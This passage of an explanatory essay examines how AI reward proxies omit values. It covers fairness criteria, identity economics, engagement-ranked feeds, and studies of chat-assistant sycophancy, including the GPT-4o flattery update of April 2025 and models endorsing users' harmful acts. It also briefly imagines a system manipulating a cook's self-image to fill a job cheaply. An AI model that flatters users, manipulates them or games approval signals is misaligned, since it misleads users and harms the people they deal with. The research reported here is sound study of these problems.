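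The other decision concerns transparency. Federal certification rules required software developers to support "source attributes", which are facts about how a decision tool was built and tested, and to manage the tool's risks. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), the federal office responsible for health software removed both requirements in a rule that takes effect on 28 December 2026. Developers had told the office that most clinicians made little use of the decision-support requirements. Discrimination law still applies to the tools, but hospitals may find it harder to learn what an algorithm predicts. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias only because they knew that the algorithm predicted cost.

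### Calibration and equal error rates

A developer who wants a prediction system to be fair has to choose among criteria that can conflict. One criterion is calibration, which requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome regardless of group. The health-cost algorithm was calibrated for cost but not for illness. A score usually can't be calibrated for both when care for equally sick groups costs different amounts. Another criterion is equal error rates, which requires the system to make each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group.

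Suppose a chain of care homes scores residents for their risk of falling in the coming year and gives extra physiotherapy to those with high scores. Without help, 60% of residents with high scores and 10% of those with low scores would fall. These rates are the same for women and men, so the score is calibrated. But more women than men are at high risk.

| | 100 women | 100 men |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 60, of whom 36 would fall | 20, of whom 12 would fall |
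| Low score | 40, of whom 4 would fall | 80, of whom 8 would fall |
| Missed cases, among those who would fall | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| False alarms, among those who would not fall | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A man who is going to fall is four times as likely as a woman to miss out on physiotherapy. The homes could make the two rates equal by also treating 60 of the 80 low-scoring men, chosen at random. Six more of the men who would fall would then get physiotherapy, leaving two of those 20 without it. But 62 of the 80 men who would not fall would also get it, a false-alarm rate of 78%. Only 18 of the 80 men treated, or 23%, would have fallen without physiotherapy, compared with 60% of the women treated.

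The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who would fall, v the share of those selected for treatment who would fall, and m the share of missed cases. Then:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

The false-alarm rate is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.4 for the women and 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 0.1 for the men. If v and m are the same for both groups but p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ too, unless the system never selects anyone who would not fall. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge the conflict. They used calibration because it suited hospitals' use of the score to find the sickest patients.

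The right fairness criterion depends on what happens to the people the system selects. Unnecessary physiotherapy does little harm, so the care homes might worry most about missed cases. If a high score instead meant that staff stopped a resident from walking alone, false alarms would matter much more. The instruction to "add fairness" doesn't specify which error to equalize or between which groups. The homes could satisfy any of these criteria for women and men and still fail it for residents with and without dementia.

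### Agents and rules that learn to share

Some researchers have put fairness directly into the reward of a learning system. They often started from a game about shared resources. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt review, people could keep their money or contribute it to a fund that benefited everyone. In the final round, 73% contributed nothing. But when players in one study could pay to punish each other, about 80% contributed everything. Fehr and Schmidt use their function to explain this by envy, because people who resent a free rider's advantage will pay to reduce it.

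*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested reinforcement-learning agents whose reward fell when they earned more than others (guilt) or less than others (envy). Picking an apple puts an agent ahead for a moment, so the agents compared running averages of their recent rewards. In one game, apples grew only if someone cleaned a river, and cleaning earned no reward. In another, apples stopped growing back if the agents picked too many. Guilt helped with the river because it gave agents that were ahead a reason to clean it, and envy helped with overpicking because agents that were behind punished those that took too much.

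These agents could observe one another's rewards exactly, but a care-home scheduler cannot observe exactly how much each assistant suffers from a night shift. The designers also chose the envy and guilt weights, and valued inequity aversion mainly because it increased cooperation.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people's votes determine what was fair. Four players started with unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew and was then divided among them. The researchers trained a system to find a way of dividing the fund that players would vote for, using simulated players that imitated human behaviour. Its rule paid players largely according to the share of their own money they had contributed, which helped those who had started with little, and it gave free riders almost nothing. In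 votes among real players, it beat several rules that people had designed, including equal division.

Votes are also a proxy for fairness. A rule that cheated one player to please the other three would win by three votes to one, and the system would be rewarded for it. The players could only choose between the rules they were offered and had no say in designing them.

In a related experiment by Koster and colleagues, published in 2025, the system distributed a shared resource to players, who could give some of it back. This time its reward was the players' total return, but it learned a policy that made their earnings both larger and more equal. It gave generously when resources were plentiful and temporarily cut off players who gave nothing back. Equality helped sustain the resource, so rewarding the total was enough to produce equality. The researchers then studied this policy and wrote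 a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred that rule to the original policy.

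## Identity and status

Marta, the care home's cook, has no complaint about her pay, her shifts or how her managers treat her. The home is planning an automated kitchen and offers her 25% more to run it. Software would choose the menus, machines would do most of the cooking, and Marta would serve more meals with less effort. She turns the job down because she thinks a cook should cook. An AI system that models staff as caring only about pay and effort would predict that she accepts. A reward that counted wages and output would also score the change as an improvement.

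### A utility function with self-image

Akerlof and Kranton (2000), in *Economics and Identity*, added a person's sense of self to the standard economic model of choice. They write the utility of person j as:

U_j = U_j(a_j, a_−j, I_j)

Here a_j stands for j's own actions, a_−j for everyone else's, and I_j for j's self-image. The actions determine what j consumes, and a standard model would stop there. Self-image has its own formula:

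I_j = I_j(a_j, a_−j; c_j, ε_j, P)

The term c_j records the social categories, such as cook or manager, in which j places herself and other people. P contains the prescriptions for each category, meaning how its members should behave and what they should ideally be like. The term ε_j covers j's own given characteristics. Self-image therefore depends on the social status of j's category, on how well she matches its ideal, and on how far she and others follow its norms. (A chat assistant might also raise it through flattery.)

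In a later paper, Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, give a simple version for the workplace:

U = ln y − e + I_c − t_c · |e*(c) − e|

Income is y, and the logarithm makes each extra dollar count for less than the last. Effort is e, I_c is the utility of belonging to category c, e*(c) is the effort that the category's norm requires, and t_c is how much it hurts to depart from the norm. Marta's norm is about how she makes the meals, so her last term can be t times the share of meals she does not cook herself. Suppose t is 0.5 and the machines would cook 90% of the meals.

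| | Present job | Automated kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Logarithm of pay in thousands | 3.69 | 3.91 |
| Effort | −0.50 | −0.40 |
| Belonging to the craft | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Departure from its norm | 0 | −0.45 |
| Utility | 4.19 | 4.06 |
| Utility from pay and effort alone | 3.19 | 3.51 |

Marta would take the job for about $56,800, or for the $50,000 on offer if t were below 0.36. A reward built on pay and output includes neither the $56,800 figure nor the 0.36 threshold.

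Employers can also change what people identify with. In the 2005 model, workers who identify with their firm accept lower pay and need smaller bonuses to work hard, so a firm may profit from a costly programme to make them identify with it. Akerlof and Kranton's main example is the US military academy at West Point, which trains cadets to think of themselves above all as officers. A system that had to fill the kitchen job cheaply could likewise try to persuade Marta that modern cooks supervise machines. If it succeeded, her utility in the new job would rise, and the formula would not show whether the system had informed or manipulated her.

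### Making identity testable

Economists can fit an identity term to almost any choice after the fact. They can give Marta a high t if she refuses and a low one if she accepts. To test the theory, researchers have to establish the categories and norms before anyone chooses, predict who will refuse what, and rule out other explanations such as difficulty or reputation.

In *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply?*, Oh (2021) tested whether caste identity affects which jobs workers will accept in rural Odisha, India, where people associate some manual tasks with particular castes. Oh first surveyed local views on which tasks belonged to which castes and how the castes ranked. Oh then paired each caste task with a similar task that had no caste association, such as washing clothes with washing farming tools. In the main experiment, 630 male labourers said which one-day jobs they would accept. Every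 job paid the same for five hours and combined making paper bags with one extra task, to be done in private.

Men were about as willing to do a task that belonged to their own caste as the task it was paired with. When the task belonged to a higher-ranking caste, acceptance was 23 percentage points lower than for the paired task. When it belonged to a lower-ranking caste, the gap widened by another 28 points. The results were similar whether or not Oh made the men's choices public, so reputation probably explains little of the effect.

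A second experiment measured these refusals in money. Oh hired 106 men to make paper bags for 300 rupees a day and then offered them bonuses of up to 3,000 rupees to switch tasks for part of the time. Forty-three percent gave up at least ten times their daily wage to avoid as little as ten minutes on another caste's task. The rate was 28 percentage points lower for the partner tasks. Most of those who agreed to do a caste task wanted a bonus of no more than a tenth of a day's wage.

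The results support the idea that identity affects choice, but they fit the 2005 formula badly. In the formula, the loss grows steadily as someone departs further from the norm, whereas in Odisha acceptance dropped as soon as a job included any time on the task. Some men treated the norm like a constraint, while it hardly mattered to others. A designer who averaged their responses into a single weight would misrepresent nearly all the men.

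*A Cognitive Theory of Identity, Dignity and Taboos* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) offers a rival account that also explains why some people refuse to break a norm for any amount of money. It treats identity as a belief about one's own values. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they judge themselves by their past actions. Even working out how much money they would take to break a norm can reveal to them that they have a price, so people who value the belief that they would never break it avoid the calculation.

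In Bénabou and Tirole's model, an action is evidence of a person's values only if she chose it, so being ordered to run the machines would damage Marta's self-image less than accepting a raise to run them. Akerlof and Kranton's formula gives the same loss either way. Bénabou and Tirole also predict that people with a strongly held identity may fight fiercely to restore it after an effective challenge, while people with a weak one tend to conform.

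They also show that protecting an identity can leave people worse off. Someone who has put decades into a craft may keep investing in it for very little return, because stopping would suggest that the craft never meant much to her. In other cases, a strong identity helps people persevere with something worthwhile. A good adviser would need to know which was true of Marta before encouraging her to refuse.

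### AI and professional identity

Marta's dilemma may become common if AI takes over the tasks people like. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with creativity, happiness and freedom, and the less exposed ones with personal relationships and emotional awareness. The study estimated exposure from patents, so it identifies enjoyable tasks that AI could affect but does not show that anyone has lost them.

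The way people use AI seems to affect how meaningful their work feels. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a 2026 experiment with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. They completed a writing task without AI, by developing their own ideas with AI, or by copying and pasting its answers. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

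Copying AI output reduced people's sense of ownership by nearly 20% compared with writing by hand. It also reduced their confidence in their own ability and their sense of meaning by nearly 10%, and these two losses persisted through the second task. Working with AI on their own ideas had no such effect. But people who copied enjoyed the first task more and were happier with the result, by up to 29%. Their satisfaction dropped only when they went back to writing by hand, to 21% below that of people who had written by hand all along. A developer who rewarded an assistant for users' satisfaction right after the first task would therefore have favoured copying. The experiment lasted under half an hour, so it cannot show whether the losses last for weeks.

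Other evidence points to smaller effects, though it comes from an experiment in which nobody had a profession at stake. In *When AI Does the Work* (Nikolova, Milanova and Wang, 2026), 1,511 Americans and 2,117 people in the Netherlands rated three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Some read that a human professional had written them, and others that an AI system had. Those who saw the AI label found the task only 0.07 standard deviations less meaningful. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to contribute a slogan of their own, a relative drop of about 13% that came mainly from the Dutch sample.

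Nikolova and colleagues also cite population studies that found little or no connection between AI and job satisfaction. They suggest that AI is not yet part of most people's daily tasks. In early 2026, 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but it accounted for only 5.2% of all working hours. Averages can also hide upheaval in particular professions. For *AI and identity work*, Ahuja, Pemer and Mastio (2026) interviewed 42 patent attorneys and specialist staff at a law firm that had introduced AI. They describe how the interviewees' professional identity fragmented.

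Some of the resistance to AI at work may be fear of losing the job altogether. In *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) separated this fear from dislike of working with AI. They asked more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents to choose between imaginary occupations that differed in salary, the share of tasks done with generative AI, the risk that automation would replace the whole occupation, and opportunities for further training. The adolescents disliked working with AI overall, girls more than boys. But they welcomed more of it as long as its use stayed moderate and the risk of automation did not rise.

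### The sum of ranks

Giving Ruth a hearing doesn't diminish Maya's dignity, and Marta is just as much a cook if the home hires a second one. But status is relative, so if the residents prefer the new cook's food, Marta falls from first to second in their esteem.

Suppose the home ranks n people from 1 at the top to n at the bottom. In any order, their ranks add up to:

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

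The ranks of ten assistants add up to 55, no matter whom the managers praise or promote. Ties don't change the total, because two people who share second and third place each have a rank of 2.5. If a reward measures status by adding up everyone's rank, that term is the same for every possible decision, so it has no effect on what the system does, just as if status had been left out.

A personal AI assistant rewarded for its user's rank has the opposite problem. If it lifts her from sixth to third, three colleagues each drop a place. Suppose two evenly matched care assistants want the same senior title, worth $500 to each, and either can pay $200 for an AI tool that guarantees a win over a rival without one. With no tools, each has an even chance, worth $250. If only one buys the tool, she nets $300. If both buy it, each again has an even chance and nets $50 on average. Each does better by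 buying, whatever the other does, so both buy and end up, on average, $200 worse off than if the tool did not exist.

Managers can partly get around this limit because people care about more than one ranking. If one cook makes the best bread and another the best soup, each can be first at what matters most to her. People also differ in how much they care about rank, so a system could raise total satisfaction by giving the top places to those who care most, although this would reward people for craving status.

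### Relative income

Economists call something a positional good if its value depends on how it compares with what others have. Fred Hirsch introduced the term in the 1970s. In Sara Solnick and David Hemenway's 1998 survey, half the respondents preferred an income that was higher than other people's to one that was twice as large but lower than other people's. Respondents cared about relative position most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holiday time. So an extra day off for everyone at the care home would lose less of its value than an award for everyone. The choices were hypothetical, though, and people may not act on the preferences they report.

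In a study published in 2012, David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Employees paid less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job. Those above the median were unaffected. If that pattern is general, publicizing ranks makes lower-ranked people less satisfied without making anyone else more satisfied.

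Fehr and Schmidt's fairness function, which includes envy and guilt, would capture some of the losses to people at the bottom. But it assumes nobody enjoys being ahead, so it leaves out people who want status.

### The standing of people who use AI

Using AI can lower a worker's standing. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do judge them that way. The researchers' earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), reports that in a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI were less likely to hire someone who did.

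Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, measured how this affects work. He hired 450 freelancers in the United States to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They knew that a personnel specialist would help choose 30% of them to repeat the job at double the pay, and that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate each would be at the same AI-assisted task. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

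Workers whose AI use was visible switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when it was private. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Telling workers that the specialist knew about their strong records didn't help. They seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves most. When workers learned that public feedback on their profiles would show whether their AI use was above or below average, the share who asked for the feedback to emphasize confidence in their own judgment more than doubled.

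Money was at stake in this experiment, so workers may have wanted esteem only to get the next contract. A companion paper by Almog, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), removed any effect on pay or reputation and still found that people used AI less when they were concerned about how others saw them.

In Almog's experiment, displaying how much each worker relied on AI lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. An employer that rewards only accuracy might not expect this loss. Keeping AI use private would avoid it, but some employers need the information. A care home, for instance, may have to know whether a nurse checked a medication record herself.

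### Esteem, domination and prejudice

Some people's self-image depends on keeping others down. Akerlof and Kranton cite a study of a power plant in which male coal handlers threw a female colleague back and forth and tried to push her onto a conveyor belt, supposedly as a joke. In their own telephone survey, they described a male carpenter who taunted a female one, and 84% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that he did it because he felt less masculine. If a woman would gain 6 points of utility from a job and eight male colleagues would each lose 1 point of self-image, a hiring system that added up these numbers would reject her.

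One way to separate such claims is to ask whether a person could keep her self-respect if everyone else had equal standing. Marta could, because her pride in cooking doesn't require anyone to be beneath her, but the coal handlers could not, because their pride requires women to stay out. A designer can take their distress seriously, for example by offering them support, without letting it count against the woman's application. Equal dignity then limits which losses of status the designer may count in the reward.

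The test's result is less clear for the labourers in Odisha. The extra 28-point gap for tasks of lower-ranking castes reflects the hierarchy directly. The 23-point gap for tasks of higher-ranking castes might reflect attachment to one's own role, which looks more like Marta's pride. But the caste hierarchy also depends on each caste keeping to its own work, so a system that protected this attachment could help preserve it.

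Rank is sometimes justified. A senior nurse may have earned hers through skill, and new staff can use it to decide whom to ask. This kind of esteem is easier to defend if others could earn it too and if it rests on accurate beliefs. The penalty for using AI seems to rest on an inaccurate one. When Almog rehired some of the freelancers and had them rate one another, their pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were eventually paired with, yet they penalized three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. An employer could still reasonably want to know how well someone works without the AI if it might be unavailable on the job.

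Pride in a craft can turn into contempt. If Marta refused to eat lunch with whoever took the automated job, she would be using her identity as a cook to rank herself above that person. A system that observed only her choice of job could not distinguish this contempt from love of cooking.

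## Engagement and approval as stand-ins for a person's good

Many AI systems are rewarded according to how their users respond. For a social media feed, the reward depends on whether users reply, share or keep watching. For a chat assistant, it may depend on whether they click "thumbs up". These measures are meant to track what is good for the user, and often they do, since people seldom linger over posts that bore them or approve of useless answers. But people also reply to posts that make them angry, and they like hearing that they were right. When a system learns to provoke anger or offer reassurance to raise its score, it is engaging in specification gaming. The values lost this way include respect for other people and an honest view of oneself.

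### What Twitter's ranking selected

In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would retweet a tweet, reply to it or spend at least two minutes on it. The rationale for such rankings is that people's behavior shows what they want. This is hard to test because a feed also reflects whom each user follows, and someone who follows angry commentators will see angry tweets under any ranking.

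Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, separated the ranking from those choices. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user. For a chronological feed, the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said how it made them feel about people on each side.

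The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by readers, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
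| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of political allies | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a normal distribution, the average political tweet in the ranked feed would express more anger than about 77% of political tweets in the chronological feed. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and calmer, because platforms want people to come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

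Users liked the ranked feed slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter had found in its own randomized tests that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Engagement therefore seems to be a poor measure of what users want from political tweets. It also leaves out how users regard their political opponents, since the ranking predicts only what users will do with a tweet.

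### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated and kept the ten the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and political hostility than the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in their effect on how users saw either side.

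Even a better measure of users' wishes would not protect everyone a feed affects, because a user can sincerely want to see her opponents insulted, and a measure of her preferences leaves out their claim to respect. When several tweets tied on stated preference, Milli and colleagues favoured the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. A real platform might do better still, because the researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and the engagement ranking had selected half of them.

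The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit recorded each feed at a single moment. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline because, over time, the ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write. Some of its effects therefore appear in both feeds and can't be measured by comparing the two.

### Changing the feed for weeks or months

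A reader's reaction to one tweet may fade within minutes, so other researchers have changed people's feeds for longer. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed engaged more, and their opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

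Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, says this is because users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. Changing a faulty ranking may therefore not undo its past effects.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether new feed rankings could reduce affective polarization, which is loyalty to one's own party combined with hostility toward the other. Earlier experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X had not changed it. The study recruited 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension applied one of five new rankings to participants' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings. One new ranking promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts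 and demoted insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a third added news from credible sources.

On average, the new rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points. This change is small, but the gap has widened by only about 0.6 points a year over the past few decades. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Giving some weight to a neglected value therefore led to little loss in what the platforms optimize, as in the theoretical recommender example.

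However, users of the new feeds reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms, and their well-being and empathy for the other side did not change. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw ordinary feeds on their phones.

These experiments provide only weak evidence that engagement ranking makes people hate their opponents, and stronger evidence that it shows people angrier political posts than they say they want. But each experiment changed the feeds of a few thousand people, while authors kept writing for users whose feeds hadn't changed. If a platform changed its ranking for all users, authors might have less reason to write angry posts, and the effects could be larger.

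### How approval rewards flattery

Sycophancy in a chat assistant means telling users what pleases them or protects their self-image instead of what is accurate or good for them. Early studies tested for agreement with factual mistakes, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a broader behavior they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user, for example by telling a user who thinks she did something wrong that she did what was right for her.

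Suppose Tom, a care assistant, has called his colleague Leila lazy in front of the staff room, and asks a chatbot whether he went too far. It could answer that he humiliated her and should apologize, or that he was standing up for himself. Tom rates the answer within seconds, while he is still relieved at being told he was right or smarting from the criticism. His rating reflects something he cares about, his self-image, which Akerlof and Kranton include in their utility function. But it may not reflect whether he treated Leila fairly or whether they will be able to work together next week, and Leila doesn't get to rate the answer.

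Developers usually combine approval with other signals, so the result depends on the weights. Suppose a reward model for general quality scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model that predicts user approval scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30% of the reward, the frank answer gets a higher total, 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who adds a modest approval signal can therefore end up rewarding flattery without intending to.

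### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a very similar case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

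The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Such trials rely on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so this one missed much the same things as the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well.

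OpenAI's Model Spec, a published statement of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no measurement of it that could stop a release. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block releases over behaviour problems, even if it had only qualitative evidence of them.

All of this comes from OpenAI, which called its explanation an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from user ratings.

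### Eleven models and 2,405 people

Cheng and colleagues tested whether flattery is common and how it affects people in a paper published in *Science* in March 2026. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 1,604 participants. The journal version adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405.

They first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open models, and measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

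| Prompts | Models' average rate of endorsement |
|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 48% higher than in human answers |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 51% |
| 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 47% |

In one of the Reddit posts, described by the news site The Decoder, someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins asked whether that was wrong. The top human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

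Cheng and colleagues summarize these results by saying that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. The figure seems to be an average of gaps in percentage points, since human answers to the requests for advice endorsed the user 39% of the time and the comparison rate for the Reddit posts was 0%. That rate was 0% because the researchers picked only posts whose authors the community had condemned. The rates for the other two sets also exclude answers that did not explicitly take a side, which for the typical model left only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice. The earlier version reports that the findings hold under broader definitions that include implicit approval.

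In the three experiments, participants read responses from or chatted with an AI that either endorsed or criticized the user's behaviour. In two, they imagined themselves in a conflict for which the Reddit community had blamed them. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering AI compared with the critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

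| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People were therefore less willing to apologize or change their behaviour after the answers they rated more highly. In their messages to the other person, 50% apologized or admitted fault after flattery, compared with 75% after criticism. The flattering answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain the difference.

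Warm and machine-like answers affected people's judgment about equally. It also didn't matter whether participants believed the answer came from an AI or a human, even though they trusted the supposed human more. A label disclosing the use of AI would therefore probably not protect Tom. Some participants called the flattering model objective or honest, and it had more influence on those who saw it as objective.

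Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with criticism, leaving out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. The results therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery making people surer of themselves from that of criticism making them less sure. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, and for them a critical model could have been the misleading one. The experiments also measured Americans' intentions immediately after a single conversation, so they do not show whether anyone later failed to make up with a friend.

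### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied what happens outside experiments. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The team used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

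- Reality distortion: the user may come to hold false beliefs, for example because the model confirms a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments to the model, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion: the user leaves personal decisions or acts to the model, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship.

Of the three forms, severe potential for reality distortion was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software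 development. Reality distortion usually came from flattery rather than invention. Users sought confirmation of something they already believed, the model gave it, and they built on it.

These figures describe the potential for harm rather than harm that took place. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actual action distortion in 0.018%. Some people sent messages the model had written for them and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". For them, the loss concerned identity as well as the relationship. The true rates may be higher, because people who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so.

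The classification is also rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. If the model rated a conversation severe, a person might have rated it moderate.

### Approval and preference models

To find out whether users like such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of positive ratings than the overall average. The pattern was similar across topics.

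Ratings also stayed above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. They were well below average when distorted value judgments or actions had already led to consequences, probably because many of those users had expressed regret in the same conversation. Approval can therefore reflect harm that users notice, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may be grateful to the model that confirmed it.

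These ratings are observational. Each covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a franker answer. People who choose to rate a conversation may also differ from those who don't.

Developers rarely train directly on raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, their term for a reward model. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial prompts, kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering answers, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used best-of-N sampling, which takes N of the answers to a prompt and keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N optimizes more strongly for that score.

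Raising N did not make the chosen answers much more or less disempowering. This is better than the thumbs data might suggest, because the preference model did not strongly favour disempowering answers, though it did not reliably penalize them either. On these prompts, users' ability to judge and decide for themselves behaved much like an omitted value that doesn't compete with the rest of the reward. The prompts were deliberately extreme, and the AI grader sometimes classified seemingly equivalent answers differently, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

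### Whether users know what they want

Defenders of these measures can reply that adults know what they want, and that a developer who overrides their ratings is substituting its judgment for theirs. Sharma and colleagues partly concede this, noting that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer, and that deferring to someone else is not harmful in itself. Someone who hates writing difficult messages may be glad to leave them to a model and never regret it. Requiring the model to answer every such request with a question about values would treat that person with less respect.

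People also have good reasons to prefer an adviser that does not judge them. Experiments on emotional support in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that people expected a human to be more supportive than an AI but also more judgmental. Being spared contempt is a benefit, and a developer who trained all reassurance out of an assistant would remove that benefit along with the flattery.

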